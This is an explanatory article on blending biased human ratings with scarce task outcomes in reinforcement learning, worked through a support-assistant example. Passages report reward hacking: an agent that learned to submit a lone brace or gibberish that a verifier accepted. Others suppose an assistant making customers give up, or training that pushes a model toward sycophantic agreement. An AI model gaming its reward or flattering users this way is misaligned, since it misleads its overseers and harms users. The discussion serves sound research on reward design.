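# Combining cheap, biased human ratings with scarce outcome rewards when training an agent

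## Two signals for one goal: human ratings and task outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more common. Its rule for choosing an action in a given situation is called its policy. Rewards can come from the task itself (the robot reached the door, the code passed its tests) or from a person who judges what the agent did. Developers often have both. Human judgements tend to be plentiful and consistent but systematically wrong, while task outcomes tend to be right on average but rare and noisy. Combining them is partly a statistical problem of getting the most accurate estimate from two imperfect measurements, and partly a problem of which goal the agent ends up with.

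Suppose a software company uses an assistant built on a language model to answer support tickets. Each ticket's outcome is 1 if the customer's problem was solved and 0 if not. Finding out means calling the customer a week later, and the company has done this for only 100 tickets. Suppose also that the assistant solves half of all tickets, which gives the outcome a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 0.25, the highest possible for a yes-or-no quantity. The company also pays reviewers to rate the assistant's answers from 0 to 1. It has ratings for the same 100 tickets and for 10,000 others, and they vary less than the outcomes, with a variance of 0.04. The ratings and outcomes have a correlation of 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none, so their covariance is 0.06. A high rating is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence that a ticket was solved.

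Training can take far more attempts than any team of reviewers could read. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts the rating or preference a person would give. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this learned reward as one of the main departures from classical reinforcement learning, where the reward is part of the environment and the designer cannot change it. A learned reward gives the designer much more control, but Lambert also calls it "at best a proxy objective". The reward model inherits the reviewers' errors and adds its own prediction errors, so its output counts here as a human rating.

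The automated counterpart for outcomes is a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether an answer is correct. If the ticket is about a failed password reset, a script can test whether login now works. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists both verifiable outcomes and learned reward models as rewards that current language model training methods use.

### Why outcomes arrive late and ratings early

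A ticket usually takes several steps. The assistant searches the documentation, asks for a log file, proposes a fix and closes the ticket. What it is supposed to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ = 1 and the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, every step in the ticket has the same return. If the problem was fixed, asking for the wrong log file gets as much credit as the reply that fixed it.

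*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that sparse rewards make it hard to work out which step deserves the credit, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Similarly, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that a bare signal of success may be the right goal but still be hard to learn from. The common remedy is to reshape the reward to make it denser, but the survey warns that this tends to reward behaviour that merely accompanies success.

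A reviewer who knows the product can see at once that the assistant asked for the wrong log file. She doesn't have to wait a week for the outcome, because she can predict where that step leads.

Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, based their approach on this contrast. They describe task reward as poor in information. In many standard test problems the agent gets −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, which barely distinguishes a good move from a bad one. But task reward is also "flawless by definition", since it is part of what determines which behaviour counts as optimal. Human reinforcement is rich in information because the trainer judges an action by its expected long-run effect, and the only delay is the trainer's reaction time. But it is flawed, because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Knox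 and colleagues concede in a footnote that trainers may also give feedback only occasionally, so "rich" describes each judgement, not the number of judgements. In their experiment, they trained a simulated car with both signals at once, aiming to use human feedback to speed up early learning without making the final policy worse.

"Flawless by definition" is true of the reward for a simulated car, because the programmer wrote that reward and it doesn't stand in for some other goal. The phrase fits support tickets less well. If the follow-up calls mostly reach customers who were happy enough to answer, the recorded outcomes are biased too, and we can't rely on them to correct the bias in the ratings. The calculations that follow assume the company called a random sample.

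### Bias, variance and mean squared error

The informal words "flawed" and "noisy" can be made precise as bias and variance. Suppose the company uses a batch of tickets to compute T, an estimate of the assistant's true solve rate q. T would differ with a different batch, so let m be its average over all the batches the company might have drawn. Tsun's *Properties of Estimators I* defines the bias of T as m − q, the gap between this average and the truth. The variance of T is its average squared distance from m. If T is an average, more data of the same kind reduces its variance but not a bias that every data point shares.

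What the company actually cares about is how far T lands from the truth, and the usual measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of (T − q)². Adding and subtracting m splits it in two:

$$\text{MSE} = E\big[(T-q)^2\big] = E\big[\big((T-m)+(m-q)\big)^2\big]$$

$$= E\big[(T-m)^2\big] + 2(m-q)\,E[T-m] + (m-q)^2 = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2$$

The middle term vanishes because T − m averages to zero.

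Suppose reviewers rate answers 0.10 too high on average, so the average rating is 0.60 when the assistant solves a fraction 0.50 of its tickets. The variance of an average is the variance of one case divided by the number of cases. The square root of that variance is the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the average.

| | Average of 100 outcomes | Average of 10,000 ratings |
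|---|---|---|
| Centres on | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Bias | 0 | 0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| MSE | 0.0025 | 0.010004 |

The outcomes will put the solve rate between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95 times in 100, which is a wide range but is centered on the true rate. The ratings will give an answer between 0.596 and 0.604, which is precise but wrong. Practically all of their error is squared bias, so a million more ratings would barely reduce it, whereas 300 more outcomes would cut the outcome MSE to a quarter. In practice, this problem can't be detected from the ratings alone, because their standard error is tiny and a standard error contains no information about bias.

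A biased signal can still be more useful than an unbiased one. The lecture notes *IB Statistics* give an extreme case in which someone runs 1,000 trials and either keeps only the first, which gives an unbiased estimate, or averages them all and adds 0.01, which gives a biased one. The biased estimate is usually far more accurate. In the support example, the break-even point is a bias of about 0.05. If reviewers were off by 0.03, their 10,000 ratings would have an MSE of about 0.0009, well below that of the 100 outcomes. Which signal is more accurate depends on the size of the bias relative to the noise in the outcomes, so a company that has never compared the two on the same tickets doesn't know which to rely on.

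### How both errors reach the agent

So far nobody has trained anything. Much of modern training rests on the policy gradient, whose idea is simple: after each attempt, make the actions the agent took more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. In symbols, close to Lambert's,

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; R\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The gradient term is the direction in which to nudge θ to make that action more likely, and R, the reward or return, sets how hard to push. A negative R pushes the other way. Averaged over enough attempts, these nudges point in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

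The difficulty is getting enough attempts. The Stanford course notes *Policy Gradients* describe the estimator as unbiased but usually high in variance, because it uses one noisy return to judge every action in the attempt. Lambert adds that the variance is higher with sparse rewards, where samples are 0 or 1 instead of clustered together.

A simplified support assistant shows how each signal affects this update. Suppose it gives terse answers half the time and chatty answers the other half. Terse answers solve 55% of tickets and chatty ones 45%, but reviewers rate terse answers 0.55 on average and chatty ones 0.65. The overall solve rate is still 0.50 and the average rating is still 0.60. If the choice of style depends only on θ, the log-odds of answering tersely, the true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.45) = +0.025, which pushes the assistant toward terse answers. With ratings as the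 reward, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.65) = −0.025, an equal push toward chatty answers.

A gradient computed from 100 outcomes has a standard error of about 0.035, which is larger than the true gradient, and would point the wrong way roughly one time in four. (Subtracting the average reward from each score first, a standard refinement, reduces the standard error to about 0.025.) With 10,000 ratings the standard error is only about 0.003, but the gradient points the wrong way almost every time. The overall correlation of 0.6 doesn't prevent this, because solved tickets can get clearly higher ratings than unsolved ones within each style even when the style that solves fewer tickets gets higher ratings on average.

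Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove the general version. They study agents that practise on simulated attempts and learn from a learned reward model, though their results on reward error hold for the basic policy gradient more broadly. If the error in each reward averages zero and has nothing to do with what the agent did, the gradient stays unbiased. The error only adds variance, which shrinks in proportion to the number of attempts K. If the reward contains a systematic error, the expected squared error of the gradient is

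$$\frac{\text{variance of one attempt's gradient}}{K} + \lVert \nabla_\theta B(\theta) \rVert^2$$

where B(θ) is the total reward bias the agent can expect to collect under its current policy. This is the MSE formula again, with a second term that no number of attempts removes.

One detail in that second term is easy to miss. It contains the slope of the bias, meaning how the bias changes as the policy changes, and the level of the bias doesn't appear. Reviewers who overrate every answer by 0.10 spoil the estimate of the solve rate and leave the expected gradient alone, since the gap between terse and chatty stays the same. Reviewers who are exactly right about terse answers and 0.20 too kind to chatty ones have the same average bias of 0.10, and they reverse the direction of training. So a company that measures only the average gap between ratings and outcomes has measured the wrong thing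 for training purposes. (Even a uniform bonus can do harm if reviewers rate every step and the assistant can drag a ticket out to collect more ratings.)

### Estimating the goal and defining it

People who talk about "blending" ratings with outcomes can mean two operations that look nearly identical on paper.

In the first, the company's goal is still the solve rate, and it uses ratings because they carry information about it. It might take a weighted average of the two estimates in the table, with weight λ on the ratings and 1 − λ on the outcomes. This lets in the reviewers' error, but the company can remove it by lowering λ toward zero as follow-up calls accumulate and the outcome average gets more precise. If it kept λ at one half, its estimate would stay 0.05 too high however many outcomes it collected. Weighting every sample equally would be worse. Frankel and colleagues point out that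 pooling trusted and cheap samples this way gives a biased training objective unless the cheap labels are perfect. (In their setting the human label is the trusted one and a language model supplies the cheap one, but the mathematics is the same with the roles exchanged.) Pooling the company's 100 outcomes and 10,000 ratings equally gives 0.599, almost exactly the reviewers' estimate.

The second operation blends the two signals in the reward. The assistant receives (1 − w) times the outcome plus w times the rating, and training maximises this sum. The formula looks the same, but the ratings are now part of the objective. With w fixed, additional outcomes only help the assistant optimise the blended reward more accurately.

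If a training update uses ratings only as evidence about which changes to the agent would increase the solve rate, it is still estimation, so the distinction is not between measuring an agent and training one.

Kaufmann and colleagues make a related distinction in their survey, which covers work in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective and excludes human guidance that supplements an existing objective. Metz and colleagues describe the feedback as yielding an estimate of a true reward function that the agent cannot see, but add that in many scenarios no such function may exist, for instance when the output is a matter of taste. Ratings can be called biased only relative to a chosen goal, and this matters for the support desk as well. If the company also wants customers to feel well treated, some of the reviewers' fondness for chatty answers reflects that goal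 and isn't bias.

If the target is the solve rate, we can test any scheme for combining the two signals by imagining that follow-up calls are free and the company can learn the outcome of every ticket it handled. We then ask whether the reviewers' mistakes would still affect the assistant's behaviour.

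## Measuring the bias and noise of each signal

To find out how far off its reviewers are, the company needs tickets with both a rating and a known outcome. It draws n = 100 tickets at random, calls each customer to learn the outcome, and has a reviewer rate the answer without seeing that outcome. These tickets form the doubly scored sample, while another N = 10,000 tickets have only a rating. If h is the rating and y the outcome, the average of h − y over the sample estimates the bias μ. The company can use the same 100 pairs to estimate the variances of the outcomes and ratings and the covariance between them.

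Those three numbers determine how precise the estimated bias is:

$$\text{Var}(h-y) = \text{Var}(y)+\text{Var}(h)-2\,\text{Cov}(h,y) = 0.25+0.04-0.12 = 0.17$$

With 100 tickets, the standard error is √(0.17/100), or about 0.041. Using the same tickets for both scores reduces the error, because an easy ticket tends to raise both scores and subtracting one from the other cancels part of that effect. Comparing the average of all 10,000 ratings with the average of the 100 outcomes gives a larger standard error, 0.050, despite using more ratings.

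If the average difference is 0.10, the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. Narrowing it to ±0.02 requires 1.96² × 0.17 / 0.02², or about 1,630 tickets.

The wide interval includes the break-even bias of 0.05, below which 10,000 ratings measure the solve rate better than 100 outcomes do. More calls are slow to settle which is better, because they also make the outcome average more accurate and so lower the break-even bias. With n outcomes, the break-even bias is 0.5/√n, while the 95% interval extends 0.81/√n either side of the estimate. The company can therefore show that its ratings are worse than its outcomes if the bias is large, but with these variances it can never show at 95% confidence that they are better, unless it can also use calls from an older version of the assistant and assumes that the reviewers' bias has stayed the same.

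Real samples can be smaller still. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares people's preferences between pairs of answers with an automated correctness score. It uses people to check the score, the reverse of the roles here, but the arithmetic is the same. Eight annotators made 96 comparisons, called 39 ties, and agreed with the score in 41 of the other 57. The agreement rate is therefore 72%, with an interval from 59% to 82%, for only the pairs where the annotators saw a difference.

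### Constant offsets and bias that depends on the action

A constant offset in the ratings doesn't change the expected gradient, and some training methods remove it explicitly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's spread. Frankel and colleagues compute these scores separately for the trusted and the cheap source of reward. If a reviewer adds 0.10 to the rating of every answer on a ticket, the scores stay the same. Rating billing tickets more harshly than login tickets does no harm here either, because the assistant can't change a ticket's type.

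Only bias that differs between answers to the same ticket remains. To measure it, the company has to split its sample by type of answer. Suppose 50 of the 100 tickets got terse answers and 50 got chatty ones, and the measured bias is 0 for terse answers and 0.20 for chatty ones. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.057, and their difference has a standard error of 0.08, so the interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 0.36. That is just enough to conclude that reviewers favour chatty answers. Estimating the difference to within ±0.02 would take more than 6,000 tickets, almost four times as many as estimating the average bias that precisely.

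Bias by type of case still matters. Reviewers might favour chatty answers only on billing tickets, and an average over all tickets would understate that bias. The average bias also changes with the mix of tickets, so a correction estimated in spring may be wrong by autumn. But two styles and four ticket types already make eight groups of about a dozen tickets, each with an interval of roughly ±0.22. With so few calls, the company should choose a handful of categories in advance, because anyone who tests twenty will probably find a "significant" bias by chance.

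### Estimating the squared bias

Mean squared error contains the square of the bias, so any rule for weighting the two signals needs μ² and not μ. Squaring the estimate seems natural, but it gives too large an answer on average:

$$E\big[\bar d^{\,2}\big] = \mu^2 + \text{Var}(\bar d) = \mu^2 + 0.0017$$

Here d̄ is the average difference over the 100 tickets. If the true bias is 0.03, then μ² is 0.0009, but the squared estimate averages 0.0026, nearly three times the true value, so a company using this estimate would trust its reviewers less than it should.

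The remedy is to split the 100 tickets at random into halves A and B, estimate the bias in each, and multiply the two estimates. Their errors are independent and average zero, so the product averages exactly μ². Frankel and colleagues estimate everything they need in this way. For single numbers, their formulas are

$$\widehat{\sigma_y^2}=\tfrac{n}{4}(\bar y_A-\bar y_B)^2,\qquad \widehat{C}=\tfrac{n}{4}(\bar y_A-\bar y_B)(\bar h_A-\bar h_B),\qquad \widehat{\mu^2}=\max(0,\;\bar d_A\,\bar d_B)$$

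and the variance of the ratings has the same form as that of the outcomes. The product of the halves can come out negative, which a square can't be, so they replace negative values with zero. This brings back a little of the overstatement. If the reviewers had no bias at all, the clipped estimate would average about 0.0011, against 0.0017 for the plain square.

Splitting isn't necessary for a single number like the solve rate, because the company could subtract the estimated overstatement, 0.0017, from the square. It is more useful for gradients, where the overstatement adds up over every adjustable number in the model. Computing the correction directly would mean storing a separate gradient for each example, while splitting needs only the average gradient of each half.

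### Evidence on human raters

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings against a nine-part rubric. One reviewer scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than another who worked on the same batches, so changes in the agent can't explain the gap. The fortnight a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

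The gap between the two reviewers varied by item, so a single leniency correction would not have fixed the problem. The gap was 1.40 standard deviations on latency, where reviewers judge how long a pause is too long, and near zero on items that record an event, such as whether the video froze. The reviewer who was stricter overall was more lenient about critical failures. This reviewer's arrival in May hid a real improvement. Raw scores stayed flat over the whole period, but scores adjusted for the reviewer rose by 0.10 standard deviations a month. Zhang and Esposito can't say which reviewer was right, because they have no outcome for each interview. But if there is a right score, at least one of the reviewers was off by about 0.4 standard deviations.

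This affects how many reviewers should rate the company's doubly scored sample. Suppose the leniency of individual reviewers has a standard deviation of 0.10, and four of them rate the 100 tickets in the sample while a larger pool rates the rest. The choice of those four adds a standard error of 0.05 to the measured bias, and only using more reviewers can reduce that error.

Correlations don't show whether raters are lenient, because they ignore differences in average rating. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the output of eight systems on the same 290 items, and their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The pairwise correlations between their scores were about 0.17, which the researchers initially took for low but positive agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises differences in average rating and is 0 at chance level, was 0.014. The annotators also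 disagreed about which systems were better, and once the analysis accounted for this, the differences between systems were no longer statistically significant. The support desk's correlation of 0.6 also doesn't show whether its reviewers are too generous.

Leniency can also drift. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises common statistical models of rating for assuming that the order of the cases doesn't affect a rater's severity. It notes that a rater may change over a session or judge each case against the ones before it. Zhang and Esposito found that the gap between their two reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, more than chance would produce. Showing tickets in random order keeps drift within a session from favouring one style, but it doesn't address drift over months, so the company has to keep adding new tickets to the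 sample.

Adding raters averages out their individual errors but not the errors they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this argument to raters' state of mind in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If stress shifts each rater's judgement independently around a stable preference, the shifts average out as labels accumulate. If working conditions push most raters the same way, averaging doesn't remove the shift. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

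Other shared tendencies have been measured. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared human labels with the rule they are supposed to follow, that a summary is faithful only if the source document supports every sentence. Five language models judged each sentence separately. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average of the sentence verdicts than with the strict rule for all five models. On the other two, they did so for three of the five. An annotator then reread 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. Similarly, a support reply with five correct steps and one wrong one could get a good rating and leave the customer locked out.

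Length is harder to interpret. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared answers that researchers had designed to have a known order of quality, and about 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance was associated with length. But the better answers also tended to be longer, and the paper warns against treating the whole figure as bias. Doubly scored tickets can help here. If h − y rises with answer length, reviewers are giving length more credit than the solve rate justifies. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also tended to reward dense answers with many references, even when the references weren't credible or relevant.

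Agreement with the user has a more clearly measured effect on ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people read about a personal conflict in which the crowd's verdict had gone against the user, and an AI reply that either endorsed the user or didn't. In the other, they discussed a conflict of their own with an AI model. Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% higher in quality in both experiments. (The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments and 2,405 participants.) On a 0-to-1 scale, the two effects are about 0.11 and 0.08, close to the 0.10 in the support example. Unlike a constant offset, this bias favours one kind of answer over another, so training on such ratings would push a model toward agreeing. These raters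 were users, or were imagining themselves as the user, and paid reviewers might be less susceptible.

People may also struggle to discount a convincing argument for a false claim. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found no evidence that assistants were more persuasive overall when arguing for true claims than for false ones, though a track record of helpfulness did make them more persuasive. A reviewer who can't check an answer independently might therefore rate a confident wrong answer as highly as a right one.

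These results count as bias only relative to a chosen standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that some rating tasks, such as judging whether a factual claim is accurate, have a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, while in others the rater may be expressing a preference or exercising authority.

### Correcting suspect ratings before training

If developers could recognise biased judgements, they could give them less influence. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try this with pairwise preferences. The usual model of how a person chooses between answers a and b is

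$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta\,[r(a)-r(b)]\big)$$

where r is the reward to be learned and β describes how reliably people pick the better answer. Developers normally use one β for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own, β = logistic(k(θ − D)), where D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and θ and k set how sharply suspicion lowers the weight. When D is high, β falls toward zero and the comparison has little effect on the reward model.

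They tested this on questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, and marked the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons. A model trained with a fixed β then answered correctly 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for one trained with the adjusted weights and 42.4% for the model before this training. No fixed value of β helped, which makes sense because lowering β for every comparison doesn't change which answer most of the comparisons favor.

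The gap is impressive, but the researchers made the biased labels themselves, from known biases and known correct answers. The method also works only where the language model can recognise the bias. Correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 bias types that the model recognised with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types below 55%. The researchers also needed 20 labelled examples of each type to reverse the model's verdicts where they were systematically backwards, so the method still depends on a small sample with known answers. It may not help much with reviewers who like chatty answers, because the text of a friendly reply may contain no sign that the fix failed.

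### When the outcome is wrong

So far this section has treated outcomes as the truth. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested this assumption in mathematics, where answers should be among the easiest to check. They collected 8,000 answers and used the language model GPT-4o as the reference, after confirming that it agreed closely with human annotators. Verifiers built from handwritten rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of correct ones on average, often because of the format. For example, such a verifier may not recognise "180 minutes" as "3 hours". On the hardest of the four datasets they rejected 22% of correct answers. The problem got worse when the answers came from stronger models, which solve more of the complicated questions that the rules handle badly.

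Suppose the company replaces its phone calls with a script that recognises 86% of successful fixes. The recorded solve rate falls from 0.50 to 0.43, and the reviewers' measured bias rises from 0.10 to 0.17, because the fixes the script misses look like reviewer leniency. If it misses the same share of fixes in both styles, terse answers still score higher, at 0.47 to 0.39. But if it recognises 78% of the fixes in terse answers and 98% of those in chatty ones, the recorded rates are 0.43 and 0.44, and the outcome reward favours the worse style too. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training with rule-based and model-based verifiers, and likewise found that the choice of verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

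Using a language model as the verifier recovers some of the correct answers that rules reject, but it can also lead to wrong answers being accepted. When Huang and colleagues let an off-the-shelf model reconsider the answers the rules had rejected, the trained agent's average benchmark score rose from 55.0 to 57.3. They then fine-tuned a verifier that was more accurate on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 rounds of training, the agent had learned to submit a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish, which this verifier accepted. The agent's recorded reward jumped while its real accuracy fell, so the verifier's accuracy on the fixed set was a poor guide to its bias on the answers that training produced. With a verifier that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, the recorded reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference reward throughout.

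The same loophole can exist even when no language model does the scoring. If a support desk counts a ticket as solved when the customer doesn't write back within a week, an assistant can score well by making customers give up.

### Which cases get checked

Even accurate outcomes mislead if the company learns them only for an unrepresentative set of tickets, as can happen with complaints. Zhang and Esposito write the expected number of complaints as the number of interviews, times the probability of failure, times the probability that someone who experienced a failure reports it. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which is consistent with their finding that the agent improved. But the share of applicants who came through referrals also fell, from 79% for April postings to 44% for August postings, and referred applicants may complain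 at a different rate from others. Zhang and Esposito therefore use the complaints as evidence of the direction of the change, but not its size.

Follow-up calls can fail in the same way. Suppose 80% of customers whose problem was solved answer the call, but only 40% of the others do. The covariance of 0.06 implies that solved tickets have an average rating of 0.72 and unsolved ones 0.48.

| | All tickets | Customers who answered |
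|---|---|---|
| Share solved | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Average rating | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Measured bias | +0.10 | −0.03 |

Reviewers who are too generous by 0.10 now look slightly too harsh, and more calls would only make the company more confident of the wrong answer. The split-half estimates also fail, because both halves have the same distortion. Frankel and colleagues' method explicitly assumes that cases with and without trusted labels come from the same distribution.

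Choosing tickets by their rating also distorts the estimate of bias, but the company can correct for it. If outcomes rise roughly linearly with ratings, reviewers overrate tickets scored 0.4 by 0.20 and tickets scored 0.8 not at all, so a manager who investigates only badly rated tickets will find twice the true average bias. The company can still call about low-rated tickets more often if it calls about some tickets at every rating level, chooses them at random within each level, and weights each result by one over the probability of choosing that ticket. This weighting can't correct for customers who don't answer, because the company doesn't know how their probability of answering depends on the outcome. It would do better to take a random subset of these customers and keep trying, by email or through their account manager, until it has nearly all of their outcomes.

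## Choosing the weight when two estimates measure one quantity

Let T_u be the average of the company's 100 outcomes and T_b the average of its 10,000 ratings, which is off by μ. With an estimation weight λ on the ratings, the blend of the two is

$$T_\lambda = \lambda T_b + (1-\lambda)\,T_u$$

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem mainly for medicine, where a small randomised trial gives the unbiased estimate and a large set of ordinary patient records gives the precise one. The mathematics doesn't depend on where the two estimates come from, so it also applies to outcomes and ratings.

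### The best weight when the bias is known

The error of the blend is λ times the error of the rating average plus (1 − λ) times the error of the outcome average. Squaring this and taking the average gives

$$\text{MSE}(\lambda) = \lambda^2(\mu^2+\sigma_b^2) + (1-\lambda)^2\sigma_u^2 + 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\sigma_{bu}$$

where σ_u² and σ_b² are the variances of the outcome and rating averages (not of single tickets) and σ_bu is their covariance. This is a parabola in λ, and setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

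$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma_u^2-\sigma_{bu}}{\mu^2+v}, \qquad v = \text{Var}(T_b-T_u) = \sigma_b^2-2\sigma_{bu}+\sigma_u^2$$

where v is the variance of the gap between the two averages. If they come from different tickets, σ_bu is zero and the formula is easy to read. Noisier outcomes raise the weight on the ratings, while noisier or more biased ratings lower it. A common alternative, inverse-variance weighting, gives each estimate a weight proportional to one over its variance. That is the same formula with μ set to zero, so it is the best choice only if the ratings are unbiased.

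In the support example, σ_u² is 0.0025 and σ_b² is 0.000004. The estimate from outcomes alone has an MSE of 0.0025, and the blends compare as follows.

| Bias μ | Best λ | MSE at best λ | MSE at λ = 0.5 | MSE, inverse-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.000004 | 0.0006 | 0.000004 |
| 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0020 | 0.0031 | 0.0100 |

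Inverse-variance weighting puts 99.8% of the weight on the ratings regardless of their bias, so at a bias of 0.10 its MSE is four times that of ignoring the ratings. Equal weights work well at a bias of 0.05 but badly at 0.10. Even at 0.10, giving the ratings a weight of 0.20 cuts the MSE by a fifth compared with ignoring them.

The MSE is a parabola in λ and returns to its outcomes-only value at twice the best weight, so any λ between 0 and 2λ* improves on using outcomes alone. When the bias is 0.10, this range is 0 to 0.40. A fixed weight of 0.5 helps as long as the bias is under about 0.087, and a fixed weight of 0.2 helps up to 0.15. The smaller weight reduces the MSE less if the reviewers turn out to be accurate, leaving it at 0.0016 even with perfect ratings.

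The best weight also changes as calls accumulate. With 10,000 outcomes and a bias of 0.10, λ* falls to 0.0025, and the ratings reduce the MSE by only 0.25%. If the company kept the weight of 0.2 that was best for 100 calls, its MSE would be about 17 times the MSE from using the outcomes alone.

The best weight also depends on whether the samples overlap. Suppose the company used only the ratings on its 100 called tickets, so that σ_b² is 0.0004 and σ_bu is 0.0006. At a bias of 0.10 the best weight is 0.16. At zero bias it is 1.12, which gives the outcome average a weight of −0.12. The negative weight is correct because an unusually easy batch of tickets raises both averages, and subtracting a little of the outcome average cancels some of that increase.

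Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, prove that for independent estimates the best weight always lowers the MSE, by

$$\frac{\sigma_u^4}{\mu^2+\sigma_u^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

however large the bias is. They call this an oracle result, because nobody can compute the weight without knowing μ. It's also a slightly strange oracle. Someone who knew μ, including its sign, wouldn't bother with λ at all. They would subtract μ from the rating average and have an almost perfect estimate. The formula is more useful to someone who knows roughly how large the bias is but not which way it goes, and as a benchmark for rules that have to learn about the bias from the data.

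### Why no rule always beats the outcomes alone

Oberst and colleagues explain why, for a single quantity, a rule that uses the data to give more weight to the ratings when they are good and to the outcomes when they aren't must in some cases do worse than the outcomes alone.

Suppose the biased estimate is a made-up constant, say 0.6, which contains no information about the solve rate. A rule that improved on the outcome average at every possible bias would also improve on it here, whatever the true solve rate was. That is impossible when the data are normally distributed, because their average is admissible, meaning that no other estimate is at least as accurate for every true value and more accurate for some. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) apply the same fact to a pair of estimates in *Adapting to Misspecification*. Any rule that is more accurate than the outcome average when the bias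 is zero must be less accurate at some other bias.

In practice, the company can learn about the bias only by comparing ratings with outcomes. If the two averages are independent, the variance of their difference is σ_u² + σ_b², which is at least as large as the variance of the outcome average. For the support desk, the difference and the outcome average both have a standard error of about 0.05, so the company knows the bias no more precisely than the solve rate.

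This limit applies to a company that has only the two averages. If it has also rated the called tickets, it can use those ratings as a control variate to remove some of the outcome noise without adding bias. The limit then applies to the improved outcome estimate.

So every rule for choosing λ from the data relies on a guess about the size of the bias. The company can still choose which guess to make, and it helps to know when each rule does well or badly.

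### Performance curves and the plug-in rule

Oberst and colleagues propose drawing a performance curve, which plots the MSE of a rule, divided by the MSE of the unbiased estimate alone, against the true bias. Values below 1 mean that the rule helps. A typical curve starts below 1 when the bias is zero, crosses 1 at a point called the bias threshold, rises to a worst case, and then either falls back toward 1 or settles at a higher level.

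Their own rule is the obvious one. It takes the formula for λ* and plugs in the squared gap between the two estimates where the squared bias should be. For independent estimates,

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{(T_b-T_u)^2+\sigma_u^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

with estimated variances if the true ones are unknown. As with the squared average difference earlier, the squared gap overstates μ² on average. Here the overstatement does some good, because it makes the rule more cautious about the ratings.

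If the ratings average 0.60 and the outcomes 0.50, the rule gives the ratings a weight of 0.20 and reports a solve rate of 0.52. But suppose the true solve rate is 0.50 and the company happens to call more customers whose problems were solved, so the outcomes average 0.55. The gap shrinks to 0.05, the weight rises to 0.50, and the blend is 0.575. An oracle that knew the bias would have kept the weight at 0.20. The rule gives the ratings more weight here because the outcomes are wrong in the same direction.

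To see how much harm this does, Oberst and colleagues simulated two independent estimates, each with variance 1/n, where n = 1,000, and repeated the draw 10,000 times for each bias. The plug-in rule stopped helping at a bias of about 0.06, or roughly 2/√n. For every rule they compared except soft-thresholding (described below), harm peaked at a bias between 0.10 and 0.15, or roughly 3/√n to 5/√n, because a bias in this range is large enough to do damage but can still be mistaken for noise.

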